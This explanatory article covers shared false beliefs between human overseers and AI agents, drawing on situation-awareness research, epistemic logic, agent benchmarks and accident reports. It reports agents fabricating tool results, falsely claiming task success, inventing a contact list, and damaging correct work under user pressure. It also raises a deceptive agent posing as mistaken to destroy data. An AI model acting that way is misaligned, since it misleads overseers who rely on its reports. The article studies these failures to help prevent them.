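# Shared false beliefs between a human overseer and an AI agent about the state of a system

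## What is a shared false belief about system state?

An AI agent and the person overseeing it share a false belief about system state when both would give essentially the same wrong answer to the same question about the system. Researchers studying aircraft crews and military units were describing this kind of error in human teams by the 1990s. It now matters for AI too, because people give AI agents long computer tasks and often learn what happened only from the agents' own reports.

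For example, an engineer tells an agent to back up a database and then delete the old copy. The agent runs a backup tool, which prints a success message but writes an empty archive. Believing the backup worked, the agent reports that it is done and asks whether to go ahead with the deletion. The engineer believes this too and approves, and the agent deletes the only copy with any data in it.

### The terms

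An agent here is an AI system that takes actions in a computer system or the physical world over many steps, towards a goal that someone gave it. The overseer is the person responsible for noticing when the agent's work has gone wrong and stepping in, who in the example is the engineer. System state means the facts at a given moment about the thing acted on, such as which files exist, which valve is open or where a ship is. In the example, the relevant state is the archive's contents.

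Ground truth is the best available record of the system's state. Saner, Bolstad and colleagues (2009), in *Measuring and Predicting Shared Situation Awareness in Teams*, point out that people seldom have access to the absolute truth, so researchers compare someone's answers with a substitute, such as what the instructor running a simulated exercise knows. For the backup, loading the archive onto a spare machine and counting the rows would provide this record. The success message would not, because it shows only that the program ran to its end.

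Human-factors researchers call a person's grasp of the relevant facts situation awareness. Endsley and Jones (1997) describe three levels of it in *Situation Awareness Information Dominance & Information Warfare*, a report for the US Air Force. Level 1 is perception, such as seeing that the archive file has a size of zero. Level 2 is comprehension, which means understanding what those facts mean for one's goals. In this case, the person realizes that an empty archive is not a backup. Level 3 is projection, which means predicting what will happen next. Here, the person foresees that deleting the old copy now would destroy the data.

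Saner and colleagues note that errors at one level can cause errors at the next. In the example, the engineer reasons correctly at levels 2 and 3, since a complete backup would make the old copy redundant. The error is at level 1, because nobody looked at the file. A different engineer might see the zero but assume the display had not refreshed, which would be an error at level 2.

Endsley and Jones define shared situation awareness as covering only the facts that both people on a job need. The pilot and the weapons officer of a strike aircraft both have to know where the target is, but each can ignore much of the other's job. Likewise, the engineer and the agent both need to know whether the data are in the archive, but the engineer can ignore which compression setting the agent picked.

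### Five ways two answers can compare

In a 2002 paper that Saner and colleagues summarise, Jones and Endsley listed five possible outcomes when two team members answer the same question about a situation. The table applies their list to the question "What does the archive contain?", whose true answer is "nothing".

| Agent's answer | Engineer's answer | Outcome | What probably happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
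| Nothing | Nothing | Accurate and shared | They repair the backup before deleting anything |
| The whole database | Nothing | Not shared; only the engineer is right | The engineer refuses the deletion |
| Nothing | The whole database | Not shared; only the agent is right | The engineer learns of the problem, if the agent mentions it |
| The whole database | Only the customer records | Different, and both wrong | The mismatch may surface when they discuss the contents, and then someone looks |
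| The whole database | The whole database | Inaccurate but shared | The deletion goes ahead |

The table has no row for two different answers that are both right. Endsley and Jones regard this case as essentially impossible because the comparison covers only facts that both people need.

The comparison works only if the agent and the engineer are answering the same question. "The backup is done" can mean that the tool has finished, which is true in the example, or that the data are safe, which is false. If the agent means the first and the engineer hears the second, they have a misunderstanding rather than a shared false belief. The question also has to be specific enough. Saner and colleagues argue that awareness comes in degrees, and a real archive might well hold forty of forty-one tables. Two people who both say it holds "the database" are then mostly right, but share an error about one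 table.

### Why agreement in error is so dangerous

Endsley and Jones call common but incorrect awareness the most dangerous of these situations. They reason that when people's pictures differ, good communication reveals the difference, and the team can then gather more information or argue it out. When both people have the same wrong picture, no disagreement alerts them to the problem, and they often persist in the error until an external event changes their minds. Endsley and Jones give the example of an F-15E crew who get a terrain warning about a mountain that shouldn't be on the path they think they are flying.

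So more conversation between the engineer and the agent would help with the three rows of the table where their answers differ, but would do little for the last row. A longer status report would repeat the error unless it happened to include something from the archive itself, such as the file size.

Confidence makes this worse. In the same report, Endsley and Jones consider how the quality of a person's awareness combines with their confidence in it. People who know their picture is poor hold back and look for more information, while people who are confident in a poor picture act boldly on it and often draw in others who take their confidence at face value. An agent's flat statement that the backup is done could easily have that effect on an engineer. Agreement probably then raises confidence further, though Endsley and Jones don't show this. They support "most dangerous" with an argument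 and an illustration, but no accident counts.

Endsley and Jones give a reason to expect shared false beliefs to last longer than errors people disagree about. Their argument is about detection, not the size of the harm, so it also applies to small errors, such as a shared false belief about the archive's filename that might waste a minute of someone's time. How much the delay matters depends on when an outside event exposes the error. A terrain warning is useful because it comes before the aircraft reaches the mountain. In the backup example, the outside event is likely to be somebody trying to restore the data, perhaps weeks after the deletion.

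### Agreement, belief and truth

Researchers disagree over whether a false understanding can count as shared awareness. Jones and Endsley say it can, and call it "inaccurate but shared". Saner and colleagues, who tried out their own scoring method in a military rescue exercise, hold that awareness is truly shared only if the two people's understandings are both accurate and alike.

They illustrate the point with two imaginary people reporting on a situation that has seven relevant facts. The reports share four items, three true and one false. The false item makes the two people appear to agree more but doesn't help them. This is a good reason to exclude false items from a score for awareness, but not to stop studying them. The word "belief" avoids the dispute, since everyone accepts that beliefs can be false.

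Philosophers and game theorists have drawn the same line more exactly. Lederman (2017), in *Uncommon Knowledge*, gives the standard definitions. People commonly know something if they all know it, all know that they all know it, and so on without end. For common belief, replace "know" with "believe" throughout. The formal difference comes down to one axiom, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) states in terms of possible situations. Let A be the set of situations in which some claim is true, and let K(A) be the set of situations in which a particular person knows the claim. Then

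K(A) ⊆ A

Under this axiom, whatever a person knows is true. Without it, the remaining axioms describe belief, which can be false. The engineer and the agent can therefore both believe that the archive holds the database when it does not, as they do here.

The philosopher David Lewis, who introduced "common knowledge" as a technical term, later called the term unfortunate because what people share in this way need not be true.

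A related idea from the study of conversation is common ground, which is what the parties take to be mutually known or assumed between them. Having the same information is not enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024) contrasts a woman who emails two friends separately to say she is coming to town with one who tells both in a single message. The friends know she is coming in both cases, but only the joint message makes it common ground between them. The same entry rejects knowledge as the basis for common ground because two people can have a false claim, such as that Napoleon was Greek, as common ground.

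In the backup example, if the agent and the engineer had each read the tool's success message privately, they would have the same false belief but no common ground about it. Once the agent writes "the backup is done" and the engineer replies "go ahead", the claim becomes common ground, and later messages can build on it without restating it.

It is hard for a group to tell its own false common beliefs from common knowledge. In *Common Ground*, Stalnaker (2002) derives the theorem that in any group, it is common belief that whatever is common belief is true. The theorem holds whether or not the belief is correct. So when the engineer and the agent find that they agree, they have learned what the other believes, but not yet whether it is true of the archive. Agreement can be good evidence when two people reach their answers separately, but here the engineer's answer came from the agent.

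A false announcement can also create a shared false belief. In one puzzle, a cook tells a table of diners that at least one of them has barbecue sauce on her face. Each diner can see every face but her own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Common Knowledge* adds that the puzzle assumes a truthful cook; otherwise the announcement creates only common belief. Suppose the cook is wrong and every face is clean. Each diner sees only clean faces, correctly reasons from the false announcement that she must be the messy one, and reaches for a napkin.

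People may never achieve strict common belief. Lederman imagines two contestants looking at a mast that is 300 cm tall. Each must allow that it may look slightly shorter to the other, and that the other must allow the same in return. After enough repetitions of this step, they lack common knowledge even that the mast is taller than 100 cm. Lederman argues that a variant of the reasoning applies to belief. A shared false belief, as defined here, requires only that two people, or a person and an agent, believe the same false thing, whatever they believe about each other's beliefs.

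### Cases that look similar

Three other situations can also end with an empty archive and no old copy, and they need different remedies.

The engineer and the agent may disagree. The engineer might suspect the archive is incomplete and say so, but then disregard that warning sign because the agent sounds sure or the deadline is close.

The agent's report may instead contradict its own evidence. For example, the tool's output might include the line "0 tables written" and the agent might still report a finished backup, through either misreading or deceit. A careful reader could discover the failure from the record of the agent's work, without checking the archive. In the original example, the record looks fine because the tool's message was itself misleading.

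Finally, the engineer may have no view of what the backup contains. People approve requests without forming an opinion about what they are approving, and in that case only the agent has a false belief. The approval doesn't show whether the engineer shares that belief, since it presupposes a good backup either way. Asking the engineer "what is in the archive?" just before the approval could reveal the difference. An honest "no idea" would suggest the engineer wasn't paying attention, while a confident "the whole database" would suggest they had bad information.

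### What "belief" can mean for an agent

Endsley and Jones wrote about people, and they say that situation awareness exists only in the human mind. We therefore need a different account of what it means for an agent to believe something, and there is no settled theory. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes two main views, one that a belief is an internal representation and the other that it is a disposition to behave in certain ways.

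Those who think beliefs are representations have to say which representations count as beliefs. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four criteria for language models, the text-predicting systems that many current agents run on: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. For an agent built around a language model with a written memory, *AI Wellbeing* (2025) offers a simpler candidate, a sentence stored in that memory, such as "Backup complete".

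Behaviour is easier for an overseer to observe. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers uses the term "quasi-beliefs" for, roughly, the beliefs an observer can ascribe to a system based on its behaviour, whether or not they are beliefs in any deeper sense. Stalnaker's account of presupposition is also useful because it covers people who merely behave as though they took a claim for granted, whatever they privately think.

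Together, these give a working definition in which an agent believes that the system is in a certain state if the agent's actions and reports presuppose that state. The agent in the example acts as if the archive contains the database. It asks to delete the old copy, under instructions that make sense only if a backup exists, and writes that the backup is done. If the engineer asked what was in the archive, it would answer "the database".

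Signs of what an agent believes sometimes conflict. An agent might report a good backup and then quietly make a second one before deleting anything. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), which tests language models for dishonesty separately from inaccuracy, has a sensible rule for such cases. It puts a model under pressure to lie about a claim, and also asks about the same claim three times without pressure. If those three answers are inconsistent, the model counts as having no belief about the claim.

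The working meaning has a serious weakness because an agent trying to destroy the data could behave exactly like the mistaken one, reporting success and asking to delete the old copy. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) explains why this is hard to fix. Whether a false statement is strategic deception depends on what the model believes, and experiments that try to change a model's belief may only get it to play a role. If the agent stopped when the task was rerun with the archive's size in plain view, that would suggest the first run was an honest error, though an agent trying to destroy the data might also stop if it knew it was being tested. An engineer who only wants to keep the data can check the archive without settling whether the agent was deceptive.

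## How do an overseer and an agent arrive at the same wrong picture?

In the backup example, the agent believed a misleading message and passed the error on to the engineer in its report. Shared false beliefs can arise in other ways too. Both may read the same faulty instrument, or the overseer may know only what the agent reports. The agent may accept a false premise in its instructions. A belief that was once true may go out of date. And each may treat the other's agreement as new evidence, which makes a belief look better supported than it is. Real cases often combine several of these, but it helps to separate them because a check that catches one can miss another.

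### Reading the same faulty instrument

Suppose an agent installs a new version of a web shop and then searches the error log for problems. The disk that holds the log filled up an hour earlier, so the server has stopped recording errors. The agent finds no new errors, and neither does the engineer overseeing it, who also checks the log. Meanwhile, customers are getting error pages. Although the agent and the engineer checked separately, they relied on the same incomplete log, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

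Agents often miss faults like this because the tool returns no error. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) reports 1,920 trials in which researchers planted faults in the tools of agents running on six models. The agents treated the fault as a problem 91.3% of the time when the tool returned an error, but only 58.8% of the time when it returned a wrong value in the right format. Even the lower figure overstates how well they detected faults, since they reported nonexistent problems at a rate of 26.8%. Prompting the agents to check after every tool call did not close the gap between the two types of fault. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) uses the term "silent ingestion" for the same weakness, in which an agent accepts bad data on first contact, before any retry. The type of fault affected how the agents failed more than the choice of model did.

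Better models help when the information they receive shows that something is missing. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents requests such as cancelling a named customer's flight reservation when two reservations matched the name. When the search returned one reservation and a total count of two, three of the newest models always looked up the second reservation and never cancelled. When it returned only the first match and no total, the same models acted on that match in at least 93% of runs.

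Zhao and colleagues also prove that no agent could do better here without asking someone. If everything an agent can look up is the same whether one record exists or two, it can't tell the cases apart, so it must act equally often in both until it asks a question.

A later experiment added a second customer with the same name and zip code to a test in which agents serve simulated shoppers. When the lookup returned the wrong customer first, 13 older agents changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations, mostly without questioning whose account it was. Two of the newest models did so in about a fifth. One agent said it had found the shopper's account, then cancelled an order on someone else's. A real shopper would have had little reason to doubt what the agent said.

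### Hearing only the agent's account

An agent is moving 212 user accounts to a new system in batches. The request for the last batch times out, and the agent wrongly assumes that it went through. It reports that all 212 accounts have moved. The engineer overseeing the agent sees only this report and believes it.

The instruments here worked, and anyone who counted the accounts on the new system would have found the mistake. The transcript (the full record of the agent's messages, tool calls and tool results) also shows the timeout, which the agent's summary leaves out. Reading the transcript could therefore expose this error, whereas in the web shop example the transcript would show only a clean log.

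Agents sometimes go further and fill a gap with an invented result. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), agents whose tools had failed invented either the missing value or an excuse for not giving it in 10% to 25% of cases. The wording of the prompt affected this rate, but whether the tool's response signalled the failure mattered most. When it did, the agents reported the failure honestly. The paper calls the invented answers dishonest, but this pattern looks more like guessing than planned deception, since an agent trying to deceive would presumably hide an explicit failure too. Either way, an engineer who reads only the final report ends up with the wrong value.

 

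Whether anyone else can see the system seems to matter a great deal. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) covers 9,876 customer-service runs by models from eight families and counts how often an agent claimed success when the system's records showed otherwise. Such claims made up 44–52% of all failures in settings where only the agent could act on the system, and 3% where a simulated user could verify the state independently. A user who can check the system can contradict a false report before the conversation ends, but the tasks in the two settings also differed, so the user's view may not explain the whole gap.

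### Taking over a false premise

An error can also start with the overseer. An engineer who has connected to the live server by mistake writes, "This is the test server, so clear out the old orders." The agent deletes them and replies that it has cleared the old orders from the test server. The engineer reads this as confirmation that it was the test server, but the agent has only repeated what the engineer said.

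Zhao and colleagues explain this with a linguistic theory of presupposition, in which a listener fills in whatever a request presupposes unless someone objects. For an agent, a tool result can serve as the objection. They tested this by adding false claims to requests. In one set of tasks, the user asked the agent to delete something, such as a folder, and said, for example, "It is empty", although the record showed one item inside. In the other, the user said "There is only one" when the search had counted two matches.

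| False claim | Agents averaged | Went ahead without the claim | Went ahead with the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| The record to be changed is empty | 27 | 67% | 28% |
| No other record matches | 18 | 65% | 78% |

Stating a false assumption about the folder made the agents more careful, apparently because it gave them something to check. Stating one about a competing record did not help and may have made things worse, though the difference across all 31 agents was small enough to be noise. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the older agents checked claims against the record they were about to change, but trusted claims about anything else unless it was in view. If that carries over to the server example, an agent would be more likely to catch the mistake when the order records were marked "live" than when it had to look up the server's name. The newest models never acted on a false claim that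 a record was empty.

Programmers often pass on to the agent their guess about what is causing a bug, which is a more tempting kind of premise. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) includes tasks whose instructions contain a plausible but wrong explanation. These tasks are modelled on real bug reports in which such explanations often misled agents. The agent has to trust what it observes in the program over what the user wrote.

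The false premise may concern the agent's own finished work. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) examines agents that accept a false accusation that they broke something, then damage correct work while trying to fix it. In some cases the agent had recognised the evidence against the accusation and did the damage anyway, which is closer to giving in to the user than to sharing the user's belief.

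### Relying on a belief that has gone stale

An overseer and an agent can share a false belief because both rely on a check that has gone out of date. For example, an agent confirms at nine in the morning that a second server holds an up-to-date copy of a database, and tells the engineer. At ten, a colleague changes a password and the copying stops. At four, the engineer asks the agent to wipe the original, and both still believe the copy is current. Rereading the transcript would only reassure them, since the morning's check was accurate. To catch the mistake, they would have to notice when the check was made and ask what could have changed since.

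Agents that keep written memories are prone to this. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 400 scenarios in which later information made an earlier memory invalid. The models often accepted outdated assumptions in users' questions. They also struggled to recognise that a change in one thing should cast doubt on related memories. The scenarios concern users' everyday lives, but the second weakness would also matter for the database, where an agent might learn that the password had changed without realising that the copying depended on it.

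A belief can also be out of date within a single step. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) analyses 100 cases in which an agent in a simulated household reasoned without taking into account what it had just observed. Probes showed that the agents had no strong belief at first, formed a strong but wrong one right after acting, and mostly kept it when the result came in. The study includes only cases of this kind, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

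### Counting agreement as evidence

The remaining route needs no new mistake about the system. It takes an existing belief and inflates the confidence behind it.

Suppose that, before hearing anything, the engineer and the agent would each put the odds that the backup is good at 4 to 1, or 80%. The tool's success message is five times as likely to appear if the backup is good as if it is bad. This number, 5, is the likelihood ratio, and Bayes' rule says to multiply the odds by it:

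4 × 5 = 20

The odds are now 20 to 1, or about 95%. The agent passes this on, and the engineer replies, "Great, we have a good backup." If the agent treats the reply as a second piece of evidence of the same strength, it multiplies again:

4 × 5 × 5 = 100

The odds are now 100 to 1, or 99%, from one observation. If the agent then writes "backup confirmed by engineer" and the engineer counts that as more evidence, the odds rise to 500 to 1.

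The mistake is multiplying by 5 a second time. The engineer knew only what the agent had reported, and would have replied the same way whether the archive was full or empty. The reply therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the odds should stay at 20 to 1, or about 95%, instead of rising to 100 to 1, or about 99%. A team that requires 98% confidence before deleting the old copy would wait at 95% and go ahead at 99%. If the engineer had opened the archive before replying, the reply would have been new evidence and should have raised the odds.

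Engineers who combine readings from several sensors call this problem double counting or "data incest". *Online Reputation and Polling Systems* (Krishnamurthy and Hoiles, 2015) gives the example of a diner who rates a restaurant highly online. A second diner, influenced by that rating, visits and also rates it highly. The first diner sees the new rating, takes it as confirmation and enters another good one.

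*State Estimation* (2026) works through a similar loop between two estimators that start with the same estimate and the same variance, V, a measure of uncertainty. They take turns sending their estimates to each other. Each combines what it receives with its own estimate using the standard rule for independent sources:

1/V_new = 1/V₁ + 1/V₂

The first exchange cuts the variance to V/2, and later ones cut it to V/3, V/5, V/8 and so on towards zero, even though no new data arrive and the estimate never changes. Once the variance reaches zero, new data can't correct the estimate because they are given no weight.

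If the estimators know exactly what information they share, they can subtract it. If they don't, they can use a more cautious rule called covariance intersection, which gives the two sources weights that add up to one:

1/V_new = w/V₁ + (1 − w)/V₂

Combining two copies of the same estimate now gives V for any value of w, but the rule also ignores real corroboration. A similar rule for the backup would correctly keep the odds at 20 to 1 after the engineer's reply, but it would also keep them there after a second, independent test that should raise them to 100 to 1.

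*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) recommends that, where possible, sensors share what is new in their measurements rather than their full conclusions. An agent would do the equivalent by writing "the tool printed a success message; I have not opened the archive" instead of "the backup is good".

People and language models don't usually multiply odds, so these figures show the direction of the error but not its likely size. An engineer who remembers saying "great" is unlikely to mistake that remark for a test. The loop is harder to spot when the claim passes through a file or ticket that doesn't show where it came from.

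*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a digital workspace. In 2025, an agent running on OpenAI's o3 model invented a list of 93 contacts. When it asked another agent to look up the list, that agent created an empty file with a suitable name. Every agent that came across the file took it as proof that the list was real, and four of them spent four days searching for it. The humans involved repeatedly told the agents that there was no list, but an overseer who saw only the file's name might well have believed that the list existed.

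### Why conversation rarely exposes the error

The engineer and the agent often don't discover the problem by talking, and *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) helps explain why. The paper uses "grounding" for the process by which people establish that they have understood each other. One person presents something, and the other accepts it by giving evidence of having understood. A nod or a fitting next step, such as answering the question, can be enough. People continue until they believe they have understood each other well enough for their current purposes, and they try to keep the total effort low.

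This process checks whether a message was understood, not whether it is true. In one of Clark and Brennan's examples, a person reads out a book's identification number and the listener repeats it. Repeating the number would catch a mishearing, but not a number that was wrong to begin with. Likewise, the agent learns from the engineer's "go ahead" that its report was clear, but neither of them learns what is in the archive.

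What the overseer and agent think a deletion is for also affects how carefully they check it. If it looks like routine tidying, a one-line report and a two-word reply seem sufficient. An empty archive would justify much more care, but they have no reason to take it if they both believe the archive is full.

Vishwarupe, Jirotka and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 designers, developers and other practitioners for *The Collaboration Gap in Human-AI Work*. They conclude that the work of finding and fixing misunderstandings often falls mainly on the human. Some teams ask the AI to restate its assumptions. That would reveal an assumption such as "this is the test server", but an engineer who held the same false belief would agree with it.

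Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*, studied how people and an AI model check their understanding when one of them can't see the work. They paired 40 people with GPT-4.1 on a puzzle. A Helper could see a target pattern of four pieces, and a Worker had to recreate it from a set of 24 without seeing the target. They communicated by text. The person was the Helper in half the pairs, and the model was the Helper in the rest. Half the Helpers also received snapshots of the Worker's board, while the others had only the chat. Each pair did a practice puzzle and then four more, and had to agree that a puzzle was solved before moving on.

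Poelitz and colleagues studied pairs in which a person was the Helper and a model was the Worker, the arrangement most like an overseer and an agent. Without a shared view, the Helper made significantly fewer repairs, meaning attempts to correct a misunderstanding, and the Worker asked for significantly fewer clarifications, such as "which red piece?". The researchers had expected more of both, because earlier studies found that human pairs talk more when they lose a shared view. Repairs and clarifications also declined over the trials, and most messages simply accepted what the other had said. The total number of words was about the same with and without the view.

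Pairs without the shared view were also less likely to recreate the target exactly (χ² = 11.57, p < 0.001), and they did not improve with practice. Both partners had to agree that each puzzle was solved, so many of their wrong boards probably reflected shared false beliefs, though some people may have had doubts and agreed just to move on.

In the chat logs, one person asked whether a placement was right, and the model replied that it couldn't see the board and went on to the next piece. Poelitz and colleagues speculate that people stopped asking because the model did so little with their questions. They stress that their results apply to GPT-4.1, which is now well behind the best models. A newer model might ask more and better questions, but without a view of the board it would still depend on the other person's description.

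## What happened when crews and machines agreed on a wrong picture?

Ships, power stations and pipelines keep automatic records, so after an accident investigators can compare what a system was doing with what its crew believed. Official investigations of three accidents describe crews who acted on a wrong picture for between two and 33 hours, although each crew had access to a source that could have corrected it. The machines were far simpler than today's AI agents, and only one, a ship's autopilot, steered automatically based on the error. The cases are still useful because the records show which checks people made and why those checks didn't help.

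### Three Mile Island, 1979

Shortly after 4:00 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps feeding water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Within seconds, pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, a relief valve opened to let steam out, and the reactor shut down, all as designed. The valve should then have closed, but it stuck open, and cooling water began to escape through it.

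A light on the control panel was on only when the valve's opening mechanism had power. When the light went off, the operators thought the valve had shut, according to *The Need for Change* (1979), the report of a presidential commission chaired by John Kemeny. But it meant only that the control system had stopped signaling the valve to open. The success message in the backup example has the same weakness.

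Another gauge strengthened the mistake by showing that the water level in the pressurizer, the tank below the relief valve, was rising even as the system as a whole lost water. The operators had been trained to avoid overfilling the system, so about four and a half minutes into the accident, they cut back the emergency pumps that had come on automatically to replace the lost water.

Other instruments showed signs of the leak. The pipe leading away from the valve reached 285°F, and one of the plant's emergency procedures gave 200°F as a sign that the valve was open. But the pipe normally ran hot because one of the valves leaked slightly, so the crew dismissed the reading. At 4:11 a.m., an alarm signalled high water in the sump of the reactor building. The gauges for the tank that collected the valve's discharge were behind the main panel, where the operators could not see them.

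At 6:22 a.m., the operators closed a backup valve, which stopped the leak 2 hours and 22 minutes after the relief valve had opened. The commission couldn't determine why they closed it. An engineer from the reactor's manufacturer recalled asking about the backup valve on a conference call. An operator testified that a supervisor arriving for the next shift had suggested closing it, but also that the crew could think of nothing else to try. If they closed it only for that last reason, they may have stopped the leak while still believing there was none. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission later required plants to have a shift technical advisor, an engineer who advises the crew in emergencies.

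More than a third of the cooling system's water had escaped in the first 100 minutes. Even after the valve was closed, the operators still did not realise that the remaining water no longer covered the core. About half of the core melted.

### The Royal Majesty, 1995

The cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston around noon on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people on board. It ran aground near Nantucket Island at 10:25 the next evening, about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but repairs and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

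The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) traces the error to the antenna cable of the ship's GPS receiver, which came loose about an hour into the voyage. Without satellite signals, the receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates the present position from an earlier one using the ship's heading and speed. These estimates did not correct for wind and current, which pushed the ship west by an average of half a mile an hour.

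The receiver signalled the change only weakly, with a one-second chirp and the letters "SOL" and "DR" in small type. The receiver was in the chart room behind the main console, and the installer had not connected its external alarm. Its data stream also marked the positions as invalid, but the autopilot's manufacturer had not programmed the autopilot to read that marker. The manufacturer expected a failed GPS receiver to send blanks, stop sending or repeat the same position. The autopilot therefore steered by the estimates as though they came from satellites. In the working sense of belief used for agents, it believed that the ship was on course.

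The autopilot also had a built-in check. It made its own dead-reckoning estimate, D, starting from the last position it had accepted, and compared this with the position from the GPS receiver, G. It sounded a loud alarm if

|G − D| > 200 metres

This check worked when G came from satellites. After the cable failed, the receiver calculated G by dead reckoning too, using the same compass and speed readings as the autopilot. The difference between the two positions stayed close to zero however far the ship strayed, so the alarm never sounded.

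The officers had reason to find the alarm's silence reassuring. The GPS signal had sometimes failed for a few minutes on earlier voyages, and the autopilot's alarm had usually gone off because the reported position jumped around. The NTSB concluded that the officers relied on this alarm instead of watching for the small letters on the receiver.

The ship's captain also required his officers to plot the position on a paper chart every hour. They copied the coordinates from the GPS receiver, so their plots agreed with the electronic map, which used the same coordinates. The hourly plot could catch an error in the map display, but not one in the GPS position.

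#### Sources that could have exposed the error

The bridge had a second position receiver, Loran-C, which used radio signals from stations on land. It showed the correct position at the site of the grounding, and investigators found no sign that it had failed earlier. The officer on watch that afternoon testified that he compared the two receivers at 5:00 and 6:00 p.m. and found that their positions were about a mile apart, but the ship's drift should have put them more than ten miles apart by then. The NTSB concluded that the officers were not deliberately cross-checking the receivers.

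A printer at the back of the bridge had also been recording the fault almost from the start. It took its course readings from the GPS receiver, and after the cable failed, the printed course alternated between 197° and 0° while the ship was steering about 336°. The printed speed stayed at 12.7 knots. Investigators later used this log to work out when the signal had disappeared.

The depth sounder could also have warned the officers. They normally set its alarm to sound when there were less than three metres of water under the ship, but on this voyage it was still set to zero, as they set it in harbour to stop it from sounding continuously. The NTSB estimated that the usual setting might have warned them as much as 40 minutes before the grounding.

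#### How the officers reassured one another

The master repeatedly asked his officers whether they had seen the buoys marking the route into Boston. This should have been a good check, because a buoy's position doesn't depend on the ship's GPS. At about 6:45 p.m., the chief officer saw an object on the radar where he expected the first buoy to be. It was probably a different buoy, which happened to be about as far from the first as the ship was from its planned route. Glare from the setting sun kept him from identifying it by eye. When the master asked, he said the ship had passed the buoy and he had detected it on radar. He didn't mention that he hadn't seen it by eye, and the master didn't ask.

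The second officer took over at 8:00 p.m. and never found the next buoy, but told the master that he had seen it. He later explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track" and that perhaps the radar had missed the buoy. He lied about the sighting, but apparently believed that the ship was on course. His report gave the master what looked like independent confirmation of the ship's position, although he had inferred it from the GPS. An AI agent that reports a test as passed because it is confident the code works would mislead its overseer in much the same way.

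Lookouts reported a yellow light, then several high red lights that turned out to be on Nantucket, and finally blue and white water ahead. The second officer acknowledged these reports but did not act on them. At about 10:20 p.m., the ship swerved unexpectedly and tilted. The master ran to the bridge and switched on the second radar at a range of 12 miles, while the radar already in use was set to six. He saw Nantucket less than 10 miles away and ordered a hard turn, but the ship grounded before the helmsman could respond. The master had the two receivers checked only after the grounding, and then learned that the GPS position was wrong.

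The NTSB says the crew missed the error for more than 34 hours, roughly the time since the ship left port. The figure is about 33 hours if counted from the last valid course in the printed log.

### The Marshall pipeline, 2010

On 25 July 2010, controllers in Edmonton, Canada, were shutting down an oil pipeline across Michigan for a planned ten hours. At 5:58 p.m., in the final minute of pumping, the pipe split open in a wetland in Marshall. Enbridge, the pipeline's owner, did not discover the rupture until 11:17 the next morning. About 843,000 gallons of crude oil escaped, and about 320 people reported symptoms consistent with exposure to it. The NTSB's *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012) attributes 81% of the spill to two attempts to restart the line during those 17 hours.

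The operator received several alarms within five minutes of the rupture. The most serious came from leak-detection software, which had detected a large imbalance in the volume of oil in the line. At 6:05 p.m., an analyst responsible for this software told the operator that the cause was column separation, a bubble of vapour in a partly filled pipe. This was plausible because both a bubble and a leak can lower the pressure and make oil appear to go missing, but column separation usually occurs where a pipeline changes height, and the land around Marshall was fairly flat.

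The alarm soon cleared, and two operators later told the NTSB that this had ended their concern about the low pressure. But the software's alarms clear after any shutdown because the oil stops flowing. This alarm would have cleared whether or not the pipe had burst, so its clearing was not evidence that the pipe was intact.

The next shift took over between 8:00 and 8:30 p.m. Enbridge did not require a written record of what the shifts told each other. The new operator and one of the two new shift leads said nobody had told them about the alarms.

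#### Two restarts

At 4:04 a.m., the new operator started the pumps. This tested the analyst's diagnosis, because the oil would eventually fill a bubble and restore the pressure, but would run out of a broken pipe. The leak alarms returned within minutes, and a second analyst again blamed column separation. Enbridge's rules required operators to shut the line down if they couldn't restore the column of oil within ten minutes. When the operator reported that the ten minutes had passed with almost no pressure beyond Marshall, a shift lead and the analyst told him to continue.

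The other shift lead had meanwhile turned to a draft procedure that allowed extra time to fill the pipe, and estimated that filling it would take about 20 minutes. By about 5:00 a.m., the operator was pumping in about 396,000 gallons an hour, but the terminal at the far end had received only 71,062 gallons since the restart. The shift lead had him shut the line down.

The control room staff still believed the problem was column separation after this failure. On a call at 6:35 a.m., a supervisor said they could either treat the alarms as a leak or treat them as column separation and try again. The analyst called the leak alarm false because the software was unreliable during column separation. This reasoning was circular, since the analyst used the diagnosis to dismiss evidence against it. With the supervisor's approval, the operator pumped for another half hour from 7:20 a.m. Pressure beyond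 Marshall never rose above 4 pounds per square inch, though it had been as high as 486 shortly before the rupture.

By then, not everyone shared the belief. During the first restart, the operator had said that either the line had drained or it was leaking. After the second, he said, "Something about this feels wrong." The operator of the receiving terminal told investigators that he had raised the possibility of a leak with both shift leads and the analyst, and that the analyst had dismissed it. The morning was therefore partly a case of people overriding a doubt rather than sharing a false belief. The first recorded doubt came about 11 hours after the rupture. The line was shut down for most of those hours, so the belief went untested.

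#### The outside caller

An operator on the third shift found the large pressure drop at Marshall during the original shutdown in the recorded data and told his shift lead. At 10:16 a.m., another shift lead asked a regional manager in Chicago whether to send someone to walk along the pipeline. The manager didn't think so, and suspected a fault in the computer or the instruments. He said, "We haven't had any phone calls," and reasoned that somebody would notice a rupture and smell it. He was content to let the control room start the line a third time.

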